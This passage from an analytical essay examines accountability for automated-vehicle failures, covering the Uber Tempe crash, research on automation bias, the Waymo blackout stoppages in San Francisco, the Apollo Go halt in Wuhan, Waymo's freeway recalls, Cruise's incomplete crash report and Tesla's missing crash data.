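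Elish's other main example is Air France 447, an Airbus crash that the NTSB compared with the 737 MAX crashes. It killed all 228 people on board. When the airspeed probes iced over, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The two pilots' controls were not linked, so neither could feel that the other was steering the opposite way. At extreme angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, as if he had made a mistake.

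She connects this to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over when it can no longer cope. By that standard the Airbus system had worked correctly, which left the pilots as the only part that could have failed. The regulator had certified the software but not the handover, even though decades of research had shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly after long periods of watching, and that their flying skills fade with disuse.

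Elish thinks only some automated systems produce a moral crumple zone. She expects operators to take the blame when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator was visibly in a position to act. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing anything was wrong unless patients complained of pain. The public learned about the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

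Early headlines about the Tempe crash focused on the self-driving car. Attention moved to Vasquez, the safety driver, after video came out showing her glancing down and gasping. Within about a week, Tempe's police chief had told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, while declining to rule out charges against Vasquez.

### Did Vasquez's own breach matter more?

Elish wrote before investigators had finished, when it was still unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at her phone or at Uber's tablet. Later evidence was much worse for Vasquez. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. For 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB concluded she had put her phone. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the 45-mile-an-hour speed limit to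 cover about half a kilometre. She told investigators that her phone had been in her bag and that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's records showed no such activity.

Vasquez also had a chance to prevent the crash. Police and investigators returned to the road at the same hour and found that a driver could see a pedestrian from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Unlike the MCAS pilots, she had accurate information in front of her and controls that worked.

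*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in Vasquez's position to respond instantly. But two to four seconds is more than an instant for someone already watching the road with her foot above the brake, as Uber's rules required. The article also classes the car as Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, which means a person must be ready to take over when the system alerts them. The NTSB thought Uber was aiming for Level 4, which doesn't require a person to be ready to take over. The classification makes little difference to Vasquez's duty to other road users, because Uber was still testing the system and employed her to watch it.

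The idea of a moral crumple zone is much stronger as a claim about who else should have answered for the crash than as a claim that Vasquez was blameless. The second claim fails because she knew her duty and broke it for reasons that had little to do with confusing technology. But while she controlled whether she watched the road, she had no say over the disabled Volvo braking, the one-second delay or the empty seat beside her. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, and Volvo's braking probably would have too, or at least made it less severe, but the criminal courts dealt only with the operator's failure.

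Uber had caught 18 operators using their phones in less than a year, with only occasional checks, which was certainly enough to show that one unsupervised person was an unreliable safeguard. A defender of the prosecutors could argue that engineers may reasonably rely on an employee to follow a clear safety rule, as a builder relies on a crane operator to stay sober. That argument would be persuasive if breaches had been rare and hard to foresee. It is hard to say whether Uber's record of breaches would have been enough for a criminal conviction.

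### Experiments on people who monitor machines

People who supervise reliable automation tend to stop watching it closely. Researchers call this automation complacency, and the NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, industrial plants and a ship that ran aground. People also get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer, so the operator and the automation are not independent, even if they share no parts.

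Suppose an automated car misses a hazard once in 1,000 hours and its operator fails to catch one in ten of those misses. The car will crash about once in 10,000 hours. If engineers make the automation ten times better, but the operator gets bored and fails to catch half the misses, it will crash about once in 20,000 hours. The car is only twice as safe, and the operator will look more negligent after each crash.

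*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's prompts instead of checking for oneself. This bias leads people to miss problems the machine did not point out (errors of omission) and to follow its bad advice despite better evidence (errors of commission). Participants worked on a simulated task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors than those who were not.

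The participants in the experiment knew in advance that they would have to justify their actions, whereas Vasquez had good reason to think that nobody would look at her video. Regular reviews by her supervisor might have changed her behaviour, but a prosecution two years after the crash could at best influence other operators. However, a short experiment cannot show whether people would remain as careful on their 73rd trip round the same streets.

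The evidence for adding a second person is less encouraging. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional two-pilot crews in a flight simulator and found that they still made the same errors as pilots working alone in earlier studies. Neither training about automation bias nor display prompts to verify automated information made a detectable difference.

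The simulator findings cast some doubt on the remedies Uber chose after the crash, which included a second operator and longer training. But the simulator crews were all trying to do their job, and a colleague in the passenger seat may do more to stop someone from watching television than to help an attentive driver notice a pedestrian. The research better supports Uber's new driver-facing camera. It sounded a chime and sent a report to the supervisor if an operator looked away from the road for several seconds, so operators knew they would soon have to explain their lapses.

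A more recent trial suggests that the problem persists with newer kinds of automation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which doctors in Pakistan received diagnostic advice from an AI chatbot. All the doctors had taken a course on using such tools. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases and diagnosed markedly less accurately. These were errors of commission by people actively working on a problem, so the trial cannot show how well anyone would monitor an uneventful drive, but it weakens the case for relying on training alone.

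In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control. If only one of the two had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. If both had, as in Tempe, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

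Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might let manufacturers off too lightly, and suggested that legislators set the safety standards for shared control. But their participants read short descriptions, while real jurors may spend weeks hearing about a company's design decisions. In 2025 a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault for a fatal crash, even though the driver, who was using its Autopilot system, had taken his eyes off the road.

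## Robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan: whole fleets waiting on one service

Uber's test car in Tempe had one operator, and nobody else could take over when she looked away. Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Their companies rely on remote assistants, and one team can serve a whole fleet. If that team falls behind, or the cars can't reach it, many cars may stop at once.

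In San Francisco, cars belonging to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, got stuck at dark traffic lights on 20 December 2025 because they were sending more requests than the remote team could promptly answer. In Wuhan, China, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic on 31 March 2026. They had reportedly lost their connection to Baidu's remote servers.

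### The blackout in San Francisco

The power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described what its cars did in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can safely go, and waits for the reply, which usually comes promptly.

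The city gave its own account two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments as well. Together, the two filings give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo's cars begin to meet dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the electrical substation where the outage began and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
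| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car then delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a burning building, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car that is blocking another fire crew |
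| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports to the city of problems with robotaxis reach their peak |

Waymo counted 829 cars that spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition of a stoppage: at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Over 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most about 64 ended with somebody coming to retrieve it. Waymo pointed out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it received.

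Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post the company published soon afterwards. This is good evidence that the cars could handle a dark signal. Even if each of the 1,593 stops had happened during a different crossing, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have gone ahead without a two-minute wait.

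But a daily total is a poor measure of the worst hour. A fleet that makes 1,593 long stops in a single afternoon and evening can close streets, whereas the same number spread evenly over a month would be a nuisance. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one robotaxi. In seven of the incidents, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

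The city was careful about how much of the disruption it attributed to Waymo. It keeps records to run emergency services, not to study robotaxis, and the blackout would have caused serious congestion even without robotaxis. The records probably also miss many incidents, because the staff who might have reported them were busy. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city recorded at least four incidents in which responders moved cars.

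### The hotline had a queue too

Firefighters who find a robotaxi in their way start with hand signals. If the car doesn't respond, they try to speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. A company representative may then reposition the car remotely or release it so a firefighter can drive it away. The last two steps depend on reaching the company, so emergency services needed Waymo's staff to override a car, just as the cars needed Waymo's staff to answer their requests for confirmation.

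During the blackout, city dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder line 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, and the city estimates that dispatchers spent a large majority of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatcher who called about the blocked fire crew at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo himself.

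Different people may have answered the hotline and the cars, which would have kept one queue from slowing the other, but the same blackout lengthened both. It also cut power at Waymo's facilities and increased the city's need for clear roads, since 911 operators received about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day and the fire department 58 per cent more. The blackout was therefore a common-cause failure that affected both the cars and the people who were supposed to rescue them.

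Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout had presented "a novel challenge". Its scale may have been new, but dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline. On 8 June 2025, while the city's emergency centre was active, they placed five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and the problem was fixed only after the mayor sent a text message. A city can't base its earthquake plans on the mayor being able to text the right person.

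### How a queue gets out of hand

A simple calculation shows why a remote team can cope for hours and then fall far behind. Suppose 800 cars are driving through a blackout, each car needs another answer 4 minutes after it gets the last one, and the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. (These numbers are invented.) Once a queue has formed, the staff are always busy, so they complete 40 answers a minute and get round all 800 cars in 20 minutes. Each car drives for 4 of those minutes and spends the rest waiting:

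$$\text{wait}=\frac{\text{cars}}{\text{answers per minute}}-\text{driving time}=\frac{800}{40}-4=16\ \text{minutes}.$$

At any moment, about 640 of the cars are stopped and 160 are moving. The staff haven't slowed down, and each one may be giving quick, correct answers.

| Cars | Answers per minute | Minutes of driving between requests | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 4 | little or none |
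| 200 | 40 | 4 | 1 minute |
| 400 | 40 | 4 | 6 minutes |
| 800 | 40 | 4 | 16 minutes |
| 800 | 80 | 4 | 6 minutes |
| 800 | 40 | 16 | 4 minutes |
| 800 | 40 | 20 | little or none |

The staff can keep up with about 160 cars. Beyond that, every 40 more cars add a minute to everyone's wait. A company that watched only its average response time would see very little wrong until it was close to the limit. This fits Waymo's account of an afternoon with few problems followed by a sudden surge, although Waymo's real queue was certainly messier than this one.

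A company could eliminate the wait for answers by employing five times as many staff, but most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Cutting the cars' requests by four-fifths would also eliminate the wait and cost much less, provided the cars can do without those answers.

Waymo chose to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. It had introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and said after the blackout that it was adapting them to the fleet's current size. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars enough context to cross more dark signals without requesting confirmation. It has also added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner.

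This is a sensible fix for another blackout, but it would help less if, say, an earthquake or a wildfire made hundreds of cars uncertain about something other than traffic lights. It also depends on a person or system recognising the blackout and marking the right region, and on the message reaching the cars while the city's power is out.

Confirmation requests protect against a car crossing when it shouldn't, so the change also removes a check. A car that sends fewer requests relies more on its own program, which every other car of its type also runs. A rocket's destruct system involves the same trade-off between missed stops and false ones. Waymo had set its cars to stop readily, which worked well while the fleet was small.

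The order in which staff answer requests also matters. If they go by arrival time, a car blocking an ambulance waits as long as one on an empty side street. Moving the blocking car to the front of the queue would barely delay the others, but staff have to know about the ambulance, and in San Francisco the people who knew about it were on hold.

### Why stopping can be safe for one car and dangerous for a hundred

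Even a single car must do more than switch off its automation to reach a minimal risk condition. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that a Pony.ai test car struck a road sign in California in October 2021, within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. A diagnostic had wrongly treated a harmless rounding difference as a sign that the car had lost track of its position. As on Ariane 5, a number-handling error caused a working machine to shut itself off while moving.

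A car that stops smoothly is in a much better state. If it stops at a junction, traffic can usually go round it, and the company can send somebody to collect it. Engineers who assess the car on its own may reasonably conclude that stopping is its safest response to uncertainty.

That conclusion doesn't carry over to a whole fleet. Suppose an ambulance has to pass ten junctions and can't get round a blocked one. If stopped cars block 1 per cent of the city's junctions, the chance that the ambulance meets at least one blockage is

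$$1-0.99^{10}\approx10\%.$$

If they block 10 per cent of the junctions, the chance is about 65 per cent. Drivers who try another route are also more likely to find it blocked.

Recovery also takes longer when many cars stop at once. If a company has ten crews and each needs half an hour to reach and remove a car, they can clear ten cars in half an hour, but a hundred will take five hours, or longer if the crews have to drive through the traffic jam the cars have caused. Long waits are also harder on passengers. Waymo instructs them to stay in the car with their seatbelts on if it can't proceed, though they may use their own judgement and leave.

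A robotaxi fleet has one policy for when to stop, so the same conditions tend to stop many of its cars. Human drivers also block junctions in a blackout, and some probably did that evening, but they decide separately, and a police officer can get most of them to move by shouting. A safety assessment that examines one car at a time, and assumes that the streets around it are otherwise working, will miss the risk of many cars stopping at once.

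### Wuhan: a stop without a blackout

In San Francisco the trouble began when the traffic lights failed, whereas in Wuhan it began with the robotaxis themselves. Police in Wuhan found that a system malfunction had stopped the Apollo Go cars, which could mean a fault in the cars' software, the company's servers or the network between them. Reports say the cars had lost their cloud connection, but the police finding did not go that far.

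If the reports are right, the Wuhan failure was a more extreme version of the queue in San Francisco. Waymo's staff answered, but too slowly, and most cars eventually drove on. A car that has lost its connection gets no answers, so extra staff wouldn't help. A message marking a region as difficult wouldn't help either, because it travels over the same connection.

The cars may have stopped by design. A watchdog that reacts to a lost signal, like the wheelchair prototype's, may suit a single vehicle. But if every car in a fleet has a watchdog that monitors contact with the same servers, one server fault can stop the whole fleet within moments, wherever each car is.

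A backup mobile connection in each car would protect against the loss of one network but not against a failure of the servers that both networks connect to. A better safeguard would be a car that can leave the traffic lane, find a legal place to stop and wait there, all without remote help. This is harder than braking where it is, and the company has to be confident that the car can do it. But a car that already drives through a city with no human driver should manage the last few hundred metres in most cases. If it can't, its remote connection is a single point of failure, and the company should design and test it as one.

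The same applies to people outside the car. A police officer who wants to clear a lane needs a way to move the car even when the company's servers are down.

### Who answered to whom

In San Francisco, people largely held Waymo accountable, and Waymo had the power to act. It owned the cars, wrote their software, set the rule about confirmation requests and decided how many people would answer them. Nobody singled out a remote assistant for blame, the way people had singled out Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe. A shared queue makes that difficult, because no one person's delay explains why a particular car stood still.

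The CPUC acted as a forum in Bovens's sense. An administrative law judge asked Waymo how many cars had stopped, for how long, why, and how that had affected the emergency services, and Waymo had to reply. It gave the number and the cause but not the durations, and it declined to speculate about the emergency services' experience. It also argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in that proceeding.

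San Francisco suffered the consequences but depended on state regulators for both rules and information. Waymo first claimed that its stoppage figures were confidential, then voluntarily released the three main ones while maintaining that claim for other data. The CPUC receives detailed reports on where the cars stop and for how long, but the city can't see them. SFMTA asked the commission to reject confidentiality claims for stops on public roads. It also wanted robotaxi companies to write emergency plans, consult local agencies about them and test them in joint exercises, with stricter requirements for larger fleets.

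Waymo has a legitimate interest in keeping some operational data from competitors. But the fire department would benefit greatly from knowing that a car stood outside a fire station for 20 minutes, and it is hard to see how a competitor could use that information. The city's request is also modest, because it mainly wants the data to plan for the next emergency.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Most of the provisions on emergencies carry out a law that the legislature passed in 2024 after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. From 1 July 2026, companies must have staff who answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and know the car's situation. Remote assistants must be able to immobilise a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow first responders'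 instructions.

Local officials can also declare an area off limits. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This should keep more cars from driving into an emergency, but it may do little about a car already stuck there. On the evening of the blackout, the city sent warnings at 5:32 and 5:37 to avoid the burning building, and a Waymo car was still blocking the street at 5:43.

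The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials, not to requests from the cars. A company could therefore meet the limit while its cars waited 15 minutes for permission to cross a junction. A limit on how long a car may stand in a traffic lane before it does something else would address these delays more directly, and it would also cover cars that lose their connection.

The new reporting rules have a similar gap. Companies must now report each "immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars got stuck at once, which are facts San Francisco lacked. But the definition covers only a car that somebody has to retrieve or drive away, in person or remotely. More than 96 per cent of the stops in San Francisco ended with the car driving on by itself, so they would not have counted, however long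 they lasted.

The consequences for companies have been mild. Police can now issue a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic rule, but the notice carries no specified penalty. By June 2026 the DMV had taken formal action against only two robotaxi companies, Pony.ai and General Motors' Cruise, and none against Waymo. Until April, the DMV could formally sanction a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, which is a drastic response to an evening of blocked streets. The new rules let it restrict a fleet's size, where and when it operates, or the types of road it uses.

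Chinese authorities responded more forcefully to the Wuhan incident by freezing permits, and Apollo Go only partially returned to the city's roads in August. A freeze gives a company a strong reason to fix the fault, but nobody can learn from the freeze alone what the fault was or who decided that the cars should stop when it occurred. Other robotaxi operators in China need that information too, because their cars may depend on remote servers in the same way.

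China also issued a mandatory safety standard for automated driving in August 2026, which comes into force in July 2027. Its effect on a fleet like Apollo Go's will depend largely on how regulators apply it when a car loses remote support. If they accept any controlled stop as a minimal risk condition, a hundred cars stopped in traffic could each meet the standard. A useful test would cut the connection to many cars at once and measure how many roads stayed open.

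### One driving program and many closed lanes

A fleet can also repeat a mistake when no team is overloaded and no connection is lost, because the cars share a driving program. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, and on 11 November the DMV used its new powers to bar them from every freeway in California.

The problem began in Phoenix, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator. On 11 April one car drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone, and it happened five more times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes where construction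 was under way.

Waymo gave two reasons, which could apply separately or together. The program sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A car might therefore steer between two cones to avoid another hazard. The recall covered 3,871 cars, all of which had the defect, according to the report.

The passengers could do little. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a car in May when it drove through a construction zone with police behind it. Slade told CBS News that he thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential area, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

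Cars with identical software can easily make the same unusual mistake at roadworks if they meet the same layout of cones, whereas seven human drivers would be unlikely to do so on the same day unless the signs were terrible. Ariane 5's two identical computers had the same weakness, but here it affects thousands of vehicles. It also makes incident counts hard to interpret, because engineers learn little more from seven cars making one mistake at one closure than from the first car, even though each car is a new danger to the workers there.

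Shared software makes repairs fast. Waymo, which owned the whole fleet, began installing its correction on 16 June, and within two weeks every car capable of driving without a human had it. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a construction zone. This helps individual cars but increases demand on a service that had already fallen behind once.

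The repair did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and that its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder of a San Francisco freeway to try to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

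The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Its order applies to passenger service and driverless testing on freeways, but not on city streets. Before April, the DMV could only have suspended a permit or taken no formal action. Its new power let it stop the freeway operations and leave the rest of the service running.

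The order applied only in California, but to the extent that the program was at fault, cars in other states had the same problem. Waymo also voluntarily suspended freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. If it had refused, each state would have had to decide for itself, or NHTSA would have had to act for the whole country.

None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, and Waymo says that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that figure is right and passengers switch to cars driven by people, taking Waymo's cars off freeways might lead to more injuries overall. But an average over all driving doesn't show that the cars are safe around closed lanes, where they keep making the same mistake and where workers on foot are most at risk. Restricting freeway driving while leaving city service alone is a reasonable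 way to account for both points.

On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes, which covers 4,488 cars and two generations of its driving system. It filed another the same day for junctions where a person directs traffic. The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that one of its cars had followed an officer's directions, then temporarily lost sight of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating the software for the manual traffic control problem on 6 November. Police officers also directed traffic at some of San Francisco's dark junctions during the blackout, so a car that crosses without asking a remote assistant has to understand their signals by itself.

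Federal investigators are also asking whether another of Waymo's repairs worked. The company updated its software in late 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses, but most of the violations NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo said the update was in place. With two repairs in doubt, regulators have good reason to want more than confirmation that every car has received new software.

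By 30 November Waymo still had no permanent fix for the closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* noted that Waymo could continue testing outside California with human safety drivers. To get the California restriction lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV will judge this largely from data that Waymo collects and submits.

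## Cruise and Tesla crashes: one company holding the evidence

A regulator that relies on a company's data, as the DMV does with Waymo's, may never learn what the company loses or leaves out. The company can then become a single point of failure in accountability. In 2023 a robotaxi from General Motors' Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to federal regulators. In 2019 a Tesla crash killed a woman in Florida. The car sent Tesla its most detailed record of the crash within minutes, but Tesla later told lawyers for the woman's family that it did not have that record.

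### How the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then moved off and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres), severely injuring her.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why, and summarised the results in a blog post in January 2024. The car had detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before hitting her. But it misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it began to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map data kept it from recognising this. It also failed to detect that the woman was underneath it.

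In this crash, whether the car stayed still depended on one judgement about where the impact had occurred, and nobody was on board to correct it. Pulling over after a light knock is often sensible because it clears the lane, which the stranded robotaxis in Wuhan did not do. A safer rule would keep a car still after any contact with a pedestrian until somebody had checked underneath. This would block more lanes, but it would not depend on the car classifying the impact correctly. Cruise changed its software and filed a recall that November.

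### What Cruise showed and what it wrote

Cruise issued its first press statement before its staff knew about the dragging. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew, including some who were about to brief NHTSA, the DMV and the San Francisco mayor's office. Those giving the briefings planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer any questions, but none of them mentioned the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. When the video froze, "Cruise employees remained silent", according to a later investigation quoted by Gizmodo.

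During their call, NHTSA's officials did not see the part of the video that showed the dragging. That afternoon Cruise sent the agency a written report that was required to describe what happened before, during and after the crash, but it also omitted the dragging. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a 2024 statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes the sequence. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day it sent the first report, but did not correct the written account in a second report ten days after the crash.

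So NHTSA had the evidence within a day, along with a misleading description. An official who reads a crash account that seems complete has less reason to check the video for a second movement.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their meeting and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. Cruise then stopped driving its cars nationwide and hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the press.

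The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It found that Cruise's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting early news reports that blamed their car for the Nissan's collision. It also criticised poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead them. Nine people left Cruise in December because of its response to the crash. The chief executive, the chief product officer and the head of communications also left.

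Cruise had chosen and paid the investigators, although it published their unflattering report. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a federal charge of providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. This does not directly contradict the law firm's finding on intent, which focused on the meetings, because the charge concerned the written report. A company may also accept a charge to end a case. Even so, the admission makes it hard to attribute the whole episode to a bad internet connection and poor judgement.

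Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise had to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million that September for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Cruise also had to submit a plan for improving its reporting, according to CarPro. Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise much more than these fines. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

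Cruise was held accountable, and it had the power to change both the car and the report. But prosecutors still needed its help. They gave Cruise credit for sharing information the government could not otherwise have obtained, which shows how much of the evidence the company still held a year after the crash.

### The record Tesla could not find

The Florida crash happened in Key Largo on the evening of 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can steer and control the car's speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and was bending to look for it when the car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

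After a serious crash, a Tesla compiles a data package that the company calls a snapshot. In this case it included sensor video, messages between the car's components and readings from its event recorder, according to Electrek (2025), an electric-vehicle website that was very critical of Tesla's conduct. Tesla can turn a snapshot into an annotated video of what the car detected and the path it planned. The car uploaded the package within about three minutes. After Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that this was standard practice. Tesla's servers then held the only copy that anybody meant to keep.

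| Date | What happened to the data |
|---|---|
| 25 April 2019 | The car uploads the snapshot and marks its own copy for deletion |
| About June 2019 | A Florida Highway Patrol investigator takes two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre, where a technician tells him the data are corrupted |
| May 2023 | The lawyers for Benavides's family and Angulo begin requesting the crash data |
| May 2024 | Tesla tells the court that it has no more data than it has already produced |
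| August 2024 | The lawyers obtain both computers from the Highway Patrol |
| October 2024 | Their experts begin recovering the snapshot and find proof that Tesla received it |
| April 2025 | A judge orders Tesla to repay the costs |

Tesla's explanation appears in Judge Beth Bloom's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Tesla normally lists each snapshot in an index under the car's computer number, then unpacks it and stores the files under a trip number. Tesla said it had searched for both numbers, found neither and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

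The plaintiffs' experts found it on the car's Autopilot computer. Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the contents are. The contents stay in memory until something overwrites them, which can happen when the computer starts up and updates its software. Tesla proposed switching the computer on to see what it held. A hacker on the plaintiffs' team known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart, strongly objected. After long negotiations, he worked instead from a forensic copy of the computer's contents.

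Within minutes of opening the copy on his laptop, he found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Over the next few days he made an annotated video of the crash. He did not testify. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, gave expert evidence for the plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. The technician at the service centre swore that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that somebody at Tesla had probably taken action to delete the copy in the company's central database. Law360 reported that a Tesla software engineer could not explain at the trial how the data had disappeared. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" but had nothing to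 hide, because the data helped its defence.

Bloom reviewed the record and was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence. She called its failure to find the data negligent. The plaintiffs had asked her to rule against Tesla on the whole case, or at least to treat the defect as proven. She refused because such penalties require bad faith and real harm to the other side's case, and the plaintiffs now had the data with three months left before trial. Tesla had to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of getting, evaluating and testing the data.

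That was a reasonable outcome for these plaintiffs, but it would not help someone whose expert found nothing. If the car's copy had been gone, the plaintiffs could not have shown that Tesla ever received the snapshot, and the judge would have had no grounds to penalise the company.

In October 2025, a judge in a different Florida case found that Tesla had wilfully disregarded two 2023 orders to produce documents (CleanTechnica, 2025). This does not prove that Tesla hid the snapshot, but it is a good reason not to leave the search for evidence entirely to the company.

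The recovery also depended on luck, because the Highway Patrol had kept the computers for five years. Wrecked cars usually go to the insurer. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to ask their insurer to keep the car until they know what happened. Keeping the car may no longer be enough, because the hacker says Tesla has tightened access to its crash data so much that he could not recover a snapshot from a similar crash today. Tighter access can protect owners' privacy and make tampering harder, but it removes a way to check whether the company's copy is complete.

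### What the data showed the jury

The annotated video showed the Tesla detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles an hour, that was about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The planned path went straight through the SUV.

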